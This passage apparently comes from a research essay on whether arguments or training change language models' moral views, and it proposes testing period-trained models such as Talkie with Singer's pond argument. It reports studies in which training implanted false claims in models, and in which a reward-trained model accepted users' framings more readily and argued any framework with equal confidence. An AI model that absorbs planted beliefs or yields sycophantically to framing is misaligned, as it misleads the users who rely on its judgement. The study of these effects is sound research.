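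Plausibility probably matters for moral claims too. Across the 24 false claims, the probability that the model gave the false answer before training predicted fairly well how deeply training implanted the claim ($r^2$ near 0.6 on most measures). If moral claims follow the same pattern, a verdict that a model already gives 30% of the time should be much easier to implant than the verdict that torture for fun is acceptable.

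Developers can also train moral reasoning without documents, by rewarding a model for good arguments. *Consistency Is Not Validity* reports on a model trained this way. It committed to verdicts more readily, and they changed less when the researchers reordered the options. But it also accepted the user's framing more often and got worse at matching fables with their morals. From the reward, it learned to argue with equal confidence for whichever ethical framework it was given. Training can therefore increase compliance, and the increase lasts because it is in the weights.

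### Models that stop at a date

Training on an argument and reading it aren't fully separate for a modern model, because its training data usually included the argument already. If a user gives it a nineteenth-century case for letting married women earn their own living, it has already been trained on the reformers, their opponents, and later books that treat the question as settled in the reformers' favor. Its answer may therefore shift because the text leads it to recall a conclusion it learned in training.

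Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, describe the same problem in forecasting, where a model that seems to predict historical events may have memorised them. To avoid this, they trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights, only on English text published between 1700 and 1913. The text comes to about 54 billion tokens, nearly all from books. Talkie, a similar model with 13 billion weights, was trained on text published before 1930.

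Telling a modern model to answer as if it lived in 1913 wouldn't be a good substitute. According to *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), giving a model examples of period writing in its prompt generally fails to reproduce the style. Further training on a few hundred examples imitates the style fairly well, but readers can still tell the output from real period writing. Neither method removes what the model knows about later events.

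Period-trained models start from different moral views. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of Classical Chinese that reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social rank, which many people now find offensive. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) gave Talkie a dozen moral statements to complete with a verdict and a reason. One was about a married woman taking a paid job when her husband can already support the household. The researchers sampled the answers repeatedly, so one can estimate Talkie's stated view much as in the meat example. They then compared 121 people who talked to Talkie with 119 who talked to GPT-5.5 to see how the conversations affected people's opinions of the past. They didn't try to change Talkie's views.

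No published experiment seems to have presented such a model with later moral arguments. The philosopher Peter Singer's 1972 argument about giving to distant strangers would be a good candidate. He argued that well-off people ought to give money to save strangers far away, just as anyone who saw a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even if it muddied their clothes. The argument about meat would be less suitable, because people had defended vegetarianism in print long before 1930.

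A researcher could ask Talkie 100 times whether a well-off person who gives nothing to famine relief does wrong, and then ask again with Singer's argument in the context. She would also test a version of the argument that has the same length and tone but contains a flawed step. If Talkie's answers changed after the sound version but not after the flawed one, she could be fairly sure that Talkie wasn't recalling how people had responded to Singer. The same result would be less convincing from a modern model, which was trained on decades of discussion of Singer's pond example, including replies to it.

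This works only if the model has no knowledge from after its cutoff date. Luo and colleagues report that Talkie correctly named the American president in 1936. To check for later knowledge, they also measured the probability that models assigned to descriptions of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. They found that period-trained models assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after their cutoff, whereas Llama 3.1 8B assigned similar probabilities throughout.

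Testing whether a model knows about later events could miss modern values it has picked up, however. Luo and colleagues point out that the usual methods of turning a base model into an assistant reintroduce modern language and habits, because they rely on modern examples or on ratings from modern models. The resulting model could know nothing of the Second World War and still be more tolerant than the books it learned from. For TypewriterLM, they built the training replies from old texts and allowed only words from the source passage, apart from a few common ones such as "the" and "this". Claude wrote many of the questions, so a little modern influence may remain.

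It is also doubtful that such a model represents the people of its time. *Chronologic* (2026) cautions that modelling old texts may not produce a model of the minds that wrote them, and that the written record is a biased sample. This matters a great deal to a historian but less in the experiment with Singer's argument, which needs only a model that hasn't already been trained on the argument.

The harder problem is that these models are less capable than modern ones. On a set of elementary-school science questions, Talkie answered 55.8% correctly and TypewriterLM 43.3%, while a modern model with only 4 billion weights answered 77.4%. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* reports that Talkie could manage only one-line computer programs. If Singer's argument left Talkie's answers unchanged, Talkie might have failed to follow the reasoning. The researcher would want to give it an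 equally long argument about something uncontroversial in its own period, such as which of two railway routes is cheaper, and see whether it reaches the right conclusion.
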